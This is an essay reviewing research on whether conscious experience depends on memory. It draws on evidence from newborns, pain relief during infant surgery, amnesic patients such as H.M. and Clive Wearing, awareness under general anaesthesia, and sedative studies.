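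| Sign | Earliest evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating brain networks | Birth | Some of this activity can occur without consciousness |
| Response to a broken pattern of beeps | First week after birth, and possibly 35 weeks of pregnancy | Infants might detect the break unconsciously |
| Attentional blink | Five months, with a related effect at three | A blink might also occur in unconscious perception |
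| McGurk effect | Five months, less consistently at four | Simpler merging of sight and sound can happen unconsciously |

The proposed ages for the start of consciousness span more than five months, so they agree only loosely. Bayne and colleagues put it at or near birth, and Frohlich, in *New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness*, does not rule out a start some weeks earlier. In their 2024 paper, Frohlich and Bayne say more cautiously that consciousness is probably in place by five months, if not before. Henry Taylor and Andrew Bremner like the method but object in *Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness* (2024) that other signs point to a late start. The answer therefore depends partly on which signs go into the cluster. If speech and explicit memory count, the date moves towards Perner and Dienes's.

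*Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* (Passos-Ferreira, 2024) discusses the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with consciousness beginning early in infancy. If four dots surround an object and stay on the screen after it vanishes, adults often don't see the object, but infants under seven months do. Many theorists think the dots affect adults by disrupting signals that travel back from higher visual areas to lower ones, and on some theories these returning signals make seeing conscious. If young infants lack these signals, then on those theories they would have no conscious vision.

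But the infants detect an object that adults miss, and it would be odd to treat this as a reason to deny that they see. Passos-Ferreira suggests there may be two sets of returning signals, an early one within the visual areas, which conscious seeing requires, and a later one from the front of the brain, which the dots disrupt. Young infants might have only the first. She admits that this is speculative, and that the theories on which consciousness requires returning signals could be wrong. Overall, she thinks the evidence favours consciousness in newborns.

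These methods can identify experience only where there is also some short-lived memory. A baby who notices a broken pattern of beeps has to remember the pattern, and on Kouider's reading a baby who shows the late wave has stored the face. Adults' reports have the same limitation. If the signs do show that newborns are conscious, they are evidence against the idea that experience requires lasting recall, but they cannot show that experience is possible with no memory at all.

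### What a baby has learned by birth

Under the stronger form of the learning claim, the start of experience depends on what a brain has to learn. If it has to learn what a mental state is, experience would start in the second year or later. If it only has to learn some regularities in what it senses, a few weeks might be enough, and these could come before birth.

Fetuses do learn. *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?* (Reissland, 2026) describes an experiment in which pregnant women swallowed capsules of powdered carrot or kale. Ultrasound showed that fetuses exposed to carrot made more laughter-like faces and those exposed to kale made more cry-like faces. When the babies smelled both at about three weeks old, they made more laughter-like faces and fewer cry-like ones at the smell they had been exposed to in the womb, even if it was kale. Newborns also prefer stories and songs that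 they heard before birth.

If this is enough learning, a newborn could be conscious even if a brain must learn to be conscious. Edelman's theory could allow this too, since a fetus that links a flavour with something good or bad already has the beginnings of a value-category memory. But the same results also fit the opposite view. Clément and Malerstein (2003), in *What is it like to be conscious?*, argue that felt experience comes first and allows a baby to form purposes and represent objects. On their view, the fetus could learn about kale because it already experienced the taste.

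The learned preference doesn't show which of these views is right, because it might not involve any feeling. An article in Scientific American makes the same point about newborns' ability to tell their mother's voice from a stranger's, which requires learning and memory but could be automatic.

Knowing when experience begins might help more in deciding whether it requires memory. Many neuroscientists think that consciousness requires connections between the cortex and the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, and these connections form at about 24 to 26 weeks of pregnancy. If they are sufficient, experience could begin as soon as they work, but if learning is also necessary, experience should begin later, after the fetus has had something to learn from.

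Premature babies offer a partial test of whether exposure to the world or brain growth drives the onset of experience. A baby born at 28 weeks has had twelve weeks of voices, light and handling by her due date, so if exposure drives the onset, she should be ahead of a baby just born at full term. If brain growth drives it, the two should be level. Hu, Cusack and Naci also scanned 73 premature babies at about their due dates. These babies had the same networks as the full-term ones, but in a disrupted form, and they did not seem to be ahead. That fits the view that growth matters more, but premature birth can harm the brain, which might cancel out a head start from learning. The networks are also only a sign of consciousness.

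### What researchers believe

Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, asked people at two conferences in 2025 whether newborns are typically conscious. Of the 247 who answered, 75% said yes, 9% said no and 16% were agnostic or gave some other answer. Respondents agreed less about when consciousness first develops.

| When consciousness first develops | Share of respondents |
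|---|---|
| Before 24 weeks of pregnancy | 13% |
| Around or after 24 weeks of pregnancy | 44% |
| At birth | 10% |
| In the first six months | 13% |
| At six months or later | 6% |
| Agnostic | 14% |

The late view that Perner, Dienes and Carruthers defended is now unpopular, at least in this group. It has also lost ground among people who favour higher-order theories, the kind of theory behind it. Fifty-four respondents named these theories among the most promising, but only 21 in the whole survey said that newborns are not conscious, so at least 33 of the 54 did not draw Carruthers's conclusion.

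Respondents made a distinction similar to Damasio's. Eighty-seven percent said newborns have sensory experiences, and the same share said they have emotional ones, but only 24% said they have cognitive ones. About half dated *self*-consciousness to six months or later.

The sample limits what these figures can show. One of the conferences was about infant consciousness, and the other was the annual meeting of an association for the scientific study of consciousness. About 22% of registered participants replied, and those with a strong interest in the question may have been more likely to do so. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers describe them as mostly Western academics and say that future surveys should include clinicians and people from other parts of the world. Neuroscientists were less likely than philosophers to say yes (66% compared with 83%). Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence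 than usual here, because none of them can check the answer.

### Operating on babies

Views about what infants feel have had serious consequences. Frohlich and Bayne recall that into the 1980s, it was not uncommon for surgeons to operate on infants without anaesthesia. Others used light anaesthesia with a muscle-paralysing drug, so the baby could not move or cry whatever she felt. Doctors also circumcised newborn boys without pain relief.

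They had several reasons. Anaesthetic drugs were dangerous for small and sick babies. Many doctors thought that a newborn's brain was too immature for pain, and that crying and pulling away were reflexes. Doubts about newborns' memory also played a part. In a 1987 review of the evidence on newborn pain, Kanwaljeet Anand and Paul Hickey listed several traditional arguments, including the idea that newborns may not remember painful experiences and so could not interpret pain as adults do. This argument combines the inference from forgetting with a version of the learning claim, since a baby who remembers no pains has nothing to compare a new one with.

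The same year, Anand and colleagues published a randomised trial in 16 premature babies who needed surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart. All received a paralysing drug and the weak anaesthetic nitrous oxide, and half also received the powerful painkiller fentanyl. The babies without fentanyl had much larger surges of adrenaline and other stress hormones, and more problems with circulation and metabolism after the operation.

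The trial gave doctors a medical reason to use better pain relief whether or not babies feel anything. It also showed that a paralysed baby can lie still while its body is under stress. It could not show that the babies who weren't given fentanyl were in pain, because stress hormones can also rise in unconscious patients.

In 1997 Anna Taddio and colleagues tested whether circumcision at birth affects how boys react to vaccination months later. They filmed 87 boys during routine vaccinations at four or six months. Some were uncircumcised. The others had taken part in an earlier trial that randomly assigned them a numbing cream or a placebo before circumcision. An assistant who did not know the boys' groups scored their facial expressions, crying and how much pain they seemed to be in. Boys circumcised with the placebo reacted most strongly, followed by those given the cream, and then the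 uncircumcised boys.

Parents decided which boys to circumcise, so the comparison with uncircumcised boys is the weaker part of the evidence. The circumcised boys were randomly assigned to cream or placebo, which makes it more likely that pain relief on the day of the operation affected the reaction months later. None of these boys will recall the circumcision, yet it seems to have had a lasting effect. That effect could be an implicit memory or a change in nerve sensitivity, and neither would prove that the operation hurt at the time. But the result counts against the assumption that a newborn retains nothing from surgery. Doctors who thought the pain was real but would not matter once forgotten were making a different argument, which also applies to adults.

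In a 2015 brain-scan study that Passos-Ferreira describes, Sezgi Goksan and colleagues poked newborns' and adults' feet with a blunt rod that adults find mildly painful. Eighteen of the twenty brain regions that responded in adults also responded in newborns, and newborns' brains responded to a poke of 128 millinewtons about as strongly as adults' brains did to one of 512. The infants' amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex, which help give pain its emotional meaning, did not respond. The regions that were active in newborns also respond to loud noises and other attention-grabbing events, so activity there is not proof of pain.

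Frohlich and Bayne leave pain out of their cluster of signs because, they argue, nobody has a well-confirmed way to tell pain in infants from nociception, the nervous system's detection of damage, which can happen without any feeling. Passos-Ferreira thinks pain is still the best explanation of how newborns behave. Besides flinching, they change how they suck, turn their heads and adjust to what has happened before, and in adults such flexible behaviour usually goes with conscious feeling. Her argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because learned adjustments can also be unconscious.

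Doctors have to decide whether to give babies anaesthetics without a conclusive argument about what babies feel. Some anaesthetics may harm a developing brain, but withholding them from a baby who feels pain would be much worse than giving them to one who feels nothing. Even Carruthers's theory did not imply that doctors should withhold them. In his 2004 paper *Suffering without Subjectivity*, he argued that creatures can suffer, and deserve sympathy, even if there is nothing it is like to be them.

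## Is a person who cannot form new memories still conscious?

Unlike babies, most adults with amnesia can say what they feel. Some have lost almost all ability to form lasting memories, yet kept talking to psychologists for decades. If experience depended on forming lasting memories, these people should have stopped having experiences when they became amnesic.

People who cannot form new memories are hardest to explain for a theory that ties experience to memory for events. Budson, Richman and Kensinger (2022), in *Consciousness as a Memory System*, argue that consciousness evolved as part of episodic memory, and that people experience the world only through memories of their perceptions, about half a second after each event.

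### Experience as a very recent memory

Budson and colleagues think we experience an event by remembering it, whereas most people assume that we experience it first and may then store it. In their view, when a dog barks, the brain unconsciously hears it, decides to cross the road and moves the legs, and the person then experiences the bark, the decision and the movement by remembering them.

They think consciousness evolved because it let animals recombine past events to plan for the future. Someone who has picked berries near a cave every autumn, and once met a bear there, can imagine one trip that ends with berries and another that ends with the bear. Reasoning and language came later and used the same ability.

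Much of their evidence concerns timing. Someone absorbed in a book may not notice a clock striking until it has stopped, yet still be able to count the strokes. In the "cutaneous rabbit" illusion, an experimenter taps a person's arm five times at the wrist, three times near the elbow and twice near the shoulder. The person feels a series of taps hopping up the arm, including at places nobody touched. The brain can't place the hops between wrist and elbow until the elbow taps arrive, so it must determine what the early taps felt like after they have happened. Similarly, a red disc shown for 40 milliseconds, followed by a green one in the same place, looks like a single yellow disc.

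The half-second figure comes from Benjamin Libet and colleagues, who found in 1979 that they had to stimulate the part of the brain that handles touch for about 500 milliseconds before people felt a tingle. Professional baseball players have about 125 milliseconds to decide whether to swing at a pitch. If Libet's figure holds generally, they decide before they consciously see the ball leave the pitcher's hand.

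Budson and colleagues argue that none of this is strange if experience is a kind of memory, because memories come after events and the brain can alter them. But the evidence shows only that experience is delayed and altered, which the brain could do by holding information briefly, without storing lasting memories. Other theories can also explain the alterations. Keuninckx and Cleeremans suggest that ordinary sensory processing produces a related illusion, in which a blue dot followed by a red one looks like a single dot that moves and changes colour. Budson and colleagues reply that this explains the movement and colour change, while their own theory explains how the brain places them earlier in time.

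Their theory also has a narrow version, in which consciousness belongs to episodic memory, and a broad version, in which sensory, working, semantic and episodic memory form one "conscious memory system" spread over the whole cortex. Amnesia is a much bigger problem for the narrow version than for the broad one.

Budson's more recent work leans towards the broad version. In 2026 he, Hinze Hogendoorn and Donna Rose Addis combined the theory with two others. Hogendoorn's *Blurred Lines* (2023) argued that consciousness represents a stretch of time, including some of the future, because signals take time to travel through the brain and an animal that relied only on them would always be acting on outdated information. Addis holds that remembering the past, experiencing the present and imagining the future are all simulations that the brain creates. According to Boston University's *Researchers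 Explain the Neural Mechanisms that Enable Conscious Experience* (2026), the three now propose that unconscious processes keep an editable best estimate of the past, present and future, which people then consciously remember. They see no hard boundary between perception and memory over periods of milliseconds to seconds.

Without that boundary, the claim that experience needs memory is much easier to defend but less informative. It might mean only that seeing something takes time and that the brain has to retain information during that time.

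### Gennaro's argument from Kant

In 1992, the philosopher Rocco Gennaro argued that every conscious creature is also self-conscious, because consciousness requires episodic memory and episodic memory requires self-consciousness. His thesis, *Does Consciousness Entail Self-Consciousness?*, makes the same kind of argument about other abilities, such as having thoughts about oneself.

Gennaro drew on Immanuel Kant and memory research to link consciousness with episodic memory. Kant had pointed out that someone who drew a line in thought but forgot each part on reaching the next would never have the idea of a whole line. A Kantian can likewise say that to see one lasting cup, and not a series of unconnected glimpses, a person must connect the present glimpse with earlier ones.

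This is a good reason to think that experience of lasting objects needs *some* memory, but working memory could supply it. Episodic memory would be necessary only if the person had to recall the earlier glimpses as events in her own past, which people don't seem to do when looking at a cup. The link between episodic memory and self-consciousness is also in doubt, since De Brigard denies that episodic memory requires the self-knowing consciousness that Tulving paired with it.

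Tulving's patient N.N., who had no episodic memories, is a difficult case for Gennaro. According to *The history of episodic memory*, Tulving's conversations with him showed that he couldn't imagine events in his own future either. If N.N. was conscious during those conversations, a person can be conscious without being able to recall any event from his life. Gennaro could reply that N.N. still remembered the start of each question by the time he heard the end, but that is working memory, not episodic memory.

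### Counting cars with H.M.

The best-known amnesic patient is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953, to treat his severe epilepsy, a surgeon removed most of the amygdala, the front half of the hippocampus and most of the entorhinal cortex from both sides of his brain. The entorhinal cortex carries signals to the hippocampus. About two centimetres of hippocampus remained on each side, but it had shrunk. After the surgery, he forgot almost every new experience within a few minutes.

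Postle (2009), in *The Hippocampus, Memory, and Consciousness*, describes a car journey during which H.M. and two young researchers each picked a colour and counted oncoming cars. H.M. picked white. He joined in an argument about whether a teal car was blue or green, reached 20 first, and chuckled when the others congratulated him. A few minutes later, one of them asked what he was thinking about, and he said he was up to 36 white cars.

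The conversation moved on to the date, the president, and then a childhood train trip to Florida, which H.M. had already described several times that day. When the driver asked about the game, H.M. didn't remember it. He couldn't say which colour had been his or who had won, even after the driver reminded him of the colours.

Postle infers that amnesia leaves many aspects of consciousness largely unaffected. During the game, H.M. judged how a colour looked, enjoyed winning and said what was on his mind, which is about as much evidence of consciousness as we get from a stranger in conversation. He lacked only the later memory of the game. If the recall claim requires memories to last longer than a few minutes, it implies that H.M. chuckled without enjoying anything and felt nothing for the 55 years after his operation.

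In *Neurotypical subjective experience is caused by a hippocampal simulation*, Matt Faw, a filmmaker who developed his theory with Bill Faw, compares the hippocampus to a newsroom. It gathers reports from all over the brain, combines them into a new memory and broadcasts it back, which gives rise to experience. The commenter Eric Thomson objected that nobody had ever suggested that H.M., who could not form new memories, lacked consciousness. Faw replied that people call H.M. conscious because he was awake, attentive and responsive, and that none of this is the same as having subjective experience.

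Faw is right that responsive behaviour doesn't prove experience, but that is equally true of people with healthy brains. To doubt H.M.'s experience in particular, we need a reason that doesn't apply to everyone else. The obvious reason is his failure to form lasting memories, but this counts against his having experiences only if Faw's theory is true. Faw also limits the theory to "neurotypical" experience, the kind that people with undamaged brains have. If H.M. had some other kind, experience doesn't require a working hippocampus.

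### Clive Wearing's diary

In 1985 herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, left the British conductor Clive Wearing with one of the most severe cases of amnesia on record. He forgot events within seconds or minutes and lost most memories of his life before the illness. He kept a diary, where he repeatedly wrote that he had just woken up. Typical entries were "I am now awake, I do live" and "this illness has been like death till now". He often crossed out earlier entries because he didn't believe he had been conscious when he wrote them.

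Wearing could still read music, play the piano and conduct a choir. These skills depend largely on implicit memory, which his illness had spared. To play a phrase properly, he also had to keep the beat and shape each bar to follow the last, so he cannot have been living in a series of unconnected instants.

Wearing's diary entries are evidence that he was conscious when he wrote them, even though he kept writing that he had only just woken up. Suppose he writes at 10:14 that he is awake for the first time, and at 10:31 crosses this out and writes the same thing again. At 10:31 he denies that he was conscious at 10:14, but he has no memory of 10:14, so his denial can only be a guess. The earlier entry is better evidence because he made it at the time. Wearing concluded from a missing memory that he had felt nothing, much as some people do about infancy.

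### Three patients in Toulouse

In August 2026, Servais, Gérard and colleagues in Toulouse described three more people who felt that they kept waking up (*Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients*). All three had autoimmune encephalitis, in which the immune system attacks the brain. Each had different antibodies, but scans of all three showed inflammation around the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides.

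| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Man, 50 | Man, 45, with lung cancer | Woman, 54 |
| Brain damage | Both sides, spreading to the left frontal cortex and insula | Both sides, worse on the right, with a shrunken left hippocampus | Both sides, worse on the right |
| General mental test (out of 30) | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Questions about the date (out of 5) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
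| Memory for words | Below the 1st percentile | 3 out of 10 on a simplified test | 3.8 to 5.0 standard deviations below average |
| Redrawing a figure from memory | 4.5 standard deviations below average | 4.5 below | 4.5 below |

If scores on the drawing test follow a bell curve, only about four healthy people in a million would do as badly as these patients. All three got the same score, which suggests they were at the bottom of the scale. On the general test, questions about time and place account for more than half the points each patient lost, so those scores are less alarming than they look. Patient 2, who forgot things within seconds to minutes, could still recognise most pictures he had seen.

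Patient 1 told the doctors that "all my perceptions feel immediate and novel", as though he had just woken up. Patient 2 felt that he had woken from a three-minute nap, and described being there "without being here". Patient 3 said, "I feel like I'm re-existing today". Patients 1 and 2 found the feeling odd, but Patient 3 and Wearing didn't seem to question it.

Servais and colleagues propose calling this "Stream of Consciousness Impairment", after William James's description of consciousness as an unbroken stream. They suggest four criteria:

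1. The person has a sudden, spontaneous and brief feeling of waking up, although she was not asleep.
2. The feeling keeps coming back.
3. She has lost memories of her own life from before the illness.
4. She has very severe anterograde amnesia, but her intellect is intact.

These criteria are provisional. The doctors didn't give Patient 2 the test of memory for his own past, so the evidence for the third criterion comes mainly from Patients 1 and 3 and from Wearing. No one yet knows what sets off an awakening or which questions would reveal one.

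The phenomenon is also less new than Servais and colleagues suggest when they write that nobody has specifically studied it. Barbara Wilson and Wearing's wife, Deborah, described his "state of just awakening" in 1995. In *Prominent and persistent loss of self-awareness in amnesia*, Wilson, Kopelman and Kapur (2008) asked whether such a loss is a delusion, an impairment of consciousness or a way of coping.

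### Why don't all amnesic patients feel they have just woken up?

If losing memory were enough to cause these awakenings, they should be common. Servais and colleagues compare their patients with several groups who don't usually report such awakenings.

- People with Korsakoff syndrome, which results from a lack of vitamin B1, have profound amnesia and often fill the gaps with false memories.
- People with Alzheimer's disease commonly have a shrunken hippocampus, but the damage builds up slowly.
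- People with transient global amnesia suddenly become severely amnesic for a few hours. They keep asking where they are, but don't say they have just woken up.

Servais and colleagues can't tell whether H.M. had the same sudden feeling as the Toulouse patients. Brenda Milner and colleagues reported in 1968 that he often described his state as "like waking from a dream". They thought he seemed like someone who is just becoming aware of his surroundings and doesn't fully understand them because he can't remember what came before. But he used much the same words each time, whereas the Toulouse patients described brief episodes in varying terms and often sounded puzzled.

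Servais and colleagues suggest that the brain adapts to gradual damage but not to sudden damage on both sides. Transient global amnesia is also sudden, though, so speed can't be the whole explanation. They also suggest that the damage has to reach beyond the hippocampus into a wider network that includes part of the thalamus, and that the awakenings happen when this network briefly falls out of sync. But Korsakoff syndrome damages much of that network too. Perhaps both conditions are necessary, or perhaps doctors have not asked other patients the right questions. Because the study had three patients and no comparison group, Servais and colleagues treat all of this as hypotheses.

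Even when the feeling of having just woken up is real, it might not mean that experience has been interrupted. A healthy person who finds herself in a room with no idea how she got there has usually just woken up. Someone with severe amnesia is in this position all day, and might conclude that she has just woken up whenever she notices it. This would explain why the feeling comes and goes while the amnesia is constant.

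Servais and colleagues prefer an explanation from Budson's theory, in which the brain fails to link each conscious moment to the one before, so the present feels like a new beginning. This can't be true of every moment, because all three patients spoke in whole sentences, and a speaker has to keep track of how a sentence started. If links fail, they must fail over longer stretches or only now and then. Dafni-Merom and Arzy (2023), in *Consciousness, Memory, and the Human Self*, suggest studying consciousness and memory through the way people represent themselves over time. That fits Patient 3's remark that she hadn't seen or heard from herself "in forever".

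Under any of these explanations, the patients were conscious while they described their awakenings. At most, they had lost the sense that their experience was continuous.

### What amnesia cannot test

Budson and colleagues accept that people with hippocampal damage are conscious in the ordinary sense and experience many perceptions, decisions and actions. They argue that such people are impaired in narrower ways, with trouble seeing subtle differences between scenes, imagining the future and updating their sense of who they are. These are real losses, but a person who has them can still have experiences such as tasting coffee.

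In *Memory and Consciousness*, the psychologist Christopher Madan argues that if H.M. and Wearing were conscious without new episodic memories, consciousness and episodic memory must be separable. He also thinks that Budson and colleagues don't distinguish clearly enough between a creature's capacity for consciousness and what it is conscious of from moment to moment. Losing episodic memory could change much of what someone is conscious of without affecting their capacity for consciousness.

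Budson and colleagues make the good point in reply that amnesic patients lose only part of the conscious memory system. Postle describes a woman whose damage was confined to the hippocampus, as far as a post-mortem could show. She had a normal IQ and could repeat six digits, or five in reverse order, and name 59 of 60 drawings, but she did badly at recalling a list of words several minutes later. Implicit memory also survives. In one experiment, amnesic patients read 16 words and ten minutes later saw the first three letters of each. They completed the words as well as healthy people did, though they were much worse at saying which words they had read.

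| Kind of memory | In severe amnesia | Do these cases show that experience is possible without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory memory | Apparently normal | No |
| Working memory | Mostly normal | No |
| Implicit memory | Mostly normal | No |
| Semantic memory | Old knowledge mostly survives, but new learning is poor | Only for new knowledge |
| Episodic memory of life before the damage | Partly preserved in H.M., lost in N.N. | Yes, if N.N. was conscious |
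| New episodic memory | Almost entirely lost | Yes |

The patients are therefore strong evidence against the recall claim if "later" means an hour or a day later. They aren't evidence against a version that requires remembering for only a few seconds, because H.M. could remember a white car for that long. They also aren't evidence against the short-span claim. And because all of them had learned normally for decades, they can't show whether a brain has to learn before it can feel.

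A patient who had lost every kind of memory would be a better test of whether experience requires memory, but she couldn't answer a question because she would forget the beginning before it ended. If Budson and colleagues said that she felt nothing, it would be hard to prove them wrong without a report from her.

Their one prediction about the hippocampus itself is that someone born entirely without it and its related structures would not have normal consciousness. The nearest known cases are people whose hippocampus was damaged around birth, and they show no obvious impairment of consciousness. But some of their hippocampus usually survives, so a defender can say the prediction hasn't had a fair test.

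Budson and colleagues treat delirium, a state of acute confusion, differently. People with delirium may run about, undress and eat, and remember none of it. Budson and colleagues suggest that they do these things without conscious awareness, and that this is why no episodic memories form. But H.M. enjoyed playing a whole game and then forgot it, so a missing memory doesn't show that a delirious person felt nothing. We would need other evidence, such as whether she can say what she sees while confused. The same difficulty arises with drugs that block memory.

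### Recognising words that nobody saw

Madan also argues the reverse, that people can use episodic memory without being conscious of it. Some of the best evidence comes from a recognition test, which most psychologists thought depended on conscious memory. In *Recognizing the unconscious*, Chong, Husain and Rosenthal (2014) ran eight experiments with 144 people, flashing words for about 12 milliseconds between patterns that hid them. In the study phase, people said whether each word named something living. Five minutes later, they judged whether each word in another series was old or new and rated their confidence.

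Chong and colleagues measured performance with *d′*, which also measures the distance between two colours. People now judged one word at a time, so if they had no bias towards "old" or "new", the share of correct answers would be Φ(*d′*/2).

| Words in the study phase | Words in the test | *d′* | Equivalent share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Hidden | 0.30 | 56% |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.27 | 55% |
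| Hidden, shown once | Hidden | 0.06 (not reliably above zero) | 51% |
| Hidden, shown twice | Hidden | 0.15 | 53% |
| Hidden, shown three times | Hidden | 0.22 | 54% |

So people could sometimes recognise words at above-chance rates even though they had not consciously seen them at study or at test. Three further experiments with words hidden at both stages gave values between 0.12 and 0.18. In one of them, the words changed from lower to upper case between study and test, so people weren't simply responding to a familiar shape.

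The effects are small and might come from a few words that people glimpsed. Chong and colleagues tried to rule this out by discarding words that people had judged correctly and confidently in the study phase. For the remaining words, people were no better than chance at saying whether the word named something living. Budson and colleagues raise the same worry about a similar experiment by Schneider and colleagues. They add that hidden words might engage the episodic system only weakly, without forming a true episodic memory.

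Trübutschek and colleagues flashed a target and asked people where it had been after a delay. People did better than chance even when they said they had seen nothing, and recordings of brain activity suggested that their brains used a different mechanism on those trials than when they saw the target. Budson and colleagues don't dispute the finding, but they object to calling this working memory. They define working memory as conscious, and say that unconscious explicit memory would amount to unconscious conscious memory. This makes their view hard to refute with such experiments, because they would classify anything people remember without awareness as another kind of memory.

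Madan would define episodic memory as memory of what happened, where and when, whether or not anyone consciously relives it. Researchers could then say that an animal has episodic memories without first settling whether it is conscious of them. Chong and colleagues tested only whether people recognised single words, so their experiments don't show that anyone can store what happened, where and when without awareness.

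## Can an experience happen and leave no trace?

Amnesia like H.M.'s can be temporary. A sedative can stop a healthy person from forming new memories for an hour or so. If she feels something during that hour and never remembers it, that would count against the recall claim. But if we question her the next day, she will give the same answer whether she suffered and forgot or felt nothing. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to question people while they are sedated, even people who cannot speak.

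### One hand left free

For many operations, anaesthetists give a drug that paralyses the muscles as well as drugs that make the patient unconscious. A paralysed patient who is still awake cannot tell anyone. In the 1970s the anaesthetist Michael Tunstall introduced the isolated forearm technique to find such patients. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one of the patient's arms before injecting the paralysing drug, to keep the drug out of the hand. She then tells the patient to squeeze her hand, and to squeeze twice if he is in pain. The anaesthetist can let the cuff down later, once the drug has bound to muscles elsewhere and little of it is left in the blood (Pandit, 2025, *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*).

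Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, used the technique on 260 adults just after a doctor had put a breathing tube into the windpipe. Twelve (4.6%) squeezed on command, and five of the twelve signalled pain. Half of those who squeezed also showed signs of a stress response, compared with 2.4% of the others. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery recalled anything that had happened during it.

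Younger patients had responded more often, so Richard Lennertz, Sanders and colleagues (2023) tested 338 people aged 18 to 40. This time 37 (11%) squeezed, including 13% of the women and 6% of the men. About half of the 37 signalled pain, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). An hour after the patients woke, the researchers asked them to recall 16 words they had heard under anaesthesia, the news site ScienceAlert reports. Nobody remembered the commands, but one person clearly recalled the surgery.

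An anaesthetised hand might twitch by chance, so Lennertz and colleagues also spoke a nonsense sentence to each patient. Thirteen patients moved after the command but not after the nonsense, and four did the reverse. If all these movements had been accidental, the split should have been about even, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would happen only about 5% of the time. Some of the squeezes were therefore probably responses to the command, though the four patients who moved only after the nonsense suggest that others were accidental.

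Older studies found much higher response rates. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a 2026 review, reports that 393 of 1,131 patients (35%) responded in the studies combined by Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018). That figure counts responses at any point while the anaesthetic was taking effect or during the operation, whereas the two international studies tested people only around the time of intubation. The choice and dose of drugs also affect the response rate. In the 2023 study, patients who received anaesthetic continuously before intubation were less likely to respond.

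Far fewer patients remember being awake during surgery than respond during it. When interviewers ask a set list of questions afterward, one or two patients in a thousand describe something that happened during the operation. When hospitals wait for patients to bring it up, about one in 20,000 do. So patients may remember something without reporting it, and a lack of memory is a poor guide to whether they responded at the time.

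### Did the patients feel anything?

If even one of the patients who squeezed twice was in pain and could not store a memory of it, the strict form of the recall claim is false. Defenders of the claim have to say that all of these patients answered without feeling anything.

Pandit's observations give some support to this. A patient who woke in agony with one hand free would surely wave it about, but patients in these studies rarely move unless someone tells them to. About 11% make occasional jerky movements, which don't always coincide with anything painful. By contrast, patients who have had no paralysing drug often jerk or grimace under light anaesthesia when the surgeon cuts, but in two studies of 300 such patients in total, none moved on command.

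Pandit suggests that paralysis rouses the brain. When the brain sends a command to move, it keeps a copy of the command and compares it with what the muscles then do. In a paralysed body the muscles don't move, and the mismatch wakes the cortex enough for the patient to follow an instruction. Moving the free hand then removes some of the mismatch, so the patient does not wake fully. Pandit admits that this could be a theory of convenience, since nobody used it to predict these patterns before they were known.

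Pandit, Ian Russell and Michael Wang disagreed in a published debate about what state the patients are in. Pandit argued that anaesthesia produces many grades of consciousness. In one of them, which he calls "dysanaesthesia", patients keep some wakefulness but are impaired enough for surgery to go ahead. Russell and Wang replied that patients cannot show more than a simple response with a single hand, so we can conclude little from the lack of a richer one. They thought it safest to treat any response as a sign that the patient is aware.

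A patient's passivity is weak evidence that he feels nothing, because heavy sedation can take away initiative as well as feeling. To follow the instruction to squeeze twice if he is in pain, he must understand a conditional sentence and check it against his own state. Awake people do this consciously, although nobody can rule out that a drugged brain does it without experience. Tunstall got much richer responses from a woman he kept largely awake but paralysed. He "conversed" with her through her hand throughout surgery. Pandit says that anaesthetists would no longer think this wise or even ethical.

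### Awake, talking and forgetful

Sedated patients who can speak are easier to interpret. Midazolam, a relative of Valium, relieves anxiety and blocks new memories, and doctors use it for unpleasant procedures such as passing a camera down the throat. In *Influence of midazolam-related genetic polymorphism on conscious sedation during upper gastrointestinal endoscopy*, a Korean study, doctors aimed for a level of sedation at which patients could still respond purposefully to speech. In *Efficacy and safety of remimazolam versus propofol for intraoperative sedation*, which compared a newer relative of midazolam with another common sedative, 69% to 80% of patients had amnesia for what happened after they received the drug.

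*Midazolam and Ketamine Produce Distinct Neural Changes in Memory, Pain, and Fear* (Vogt, Ibinson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether midazolam dulls pain or only the memory of events. Healthy volunteers lay in a scanner, heard 90 words and judged whether each named something living. An electric shock to the finger followed 30 of the words. Vogt and colleagues had adjusted the current until each person rated the pain about 7 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The volunteers did the task first on saline and then on a drug, with midazolam and ketamine given on separate days.

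| | Salt water | Midazolam |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain rating at the end (out of 10) | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Memory for details of the words next day (*d′*) | 1.78 | 0.73 |

The small drop in pain ratings could easily be due to chance, but the drop in memory could not. For someone with no bias towards answering "old" or "new", those *d′* values would correspond to about 81% and 64% correct. Ketamine had nearly the opposite effect, lowering pain ratings to about 5 while leaving memory almost intact.

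So midazolam impaired the volunteers' memory while they kept reporting nearly as much pain. But the dose was low, and they still remembered many of the words. Vogt and colleagues also didn't test whether they remembered the shocks. A better test of the recall claim would use a dose that left no memory of the shocks and collect pain ratings while the drug was acting.

Other experiments suggest that sedatives impair lasting memory separately from reducing wakefulness. Midazolam and propofol weaken the brain's electrical response to recognising a picture seen 27 seconds earlier, but not one seen 6 seconds earlier, so a sedated person's memory is much like H.M.'s. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes mice that lacked one part of a receptor on which the anaesthetic etomidate acts. The drug sedated these mice as usual but did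 not impair their memory. If memory loss and sedation were the same effect, the sedated mice should have had impaired memory too.

Researchers have also used midazolam to separate a drug experience from the memory of it. Nicholas, Banks and colleagues (2024), in *Co-administration of midazolam and psilocybin*, gave people midazolam along with psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms. According to a follow-up paper, *Electrophysiological effects of psilocybin co-administered with midazolam*, they chose doses meant to preserve the experience while blocking its storage. This design makes sense only if people can have experiences that they are unable to store.

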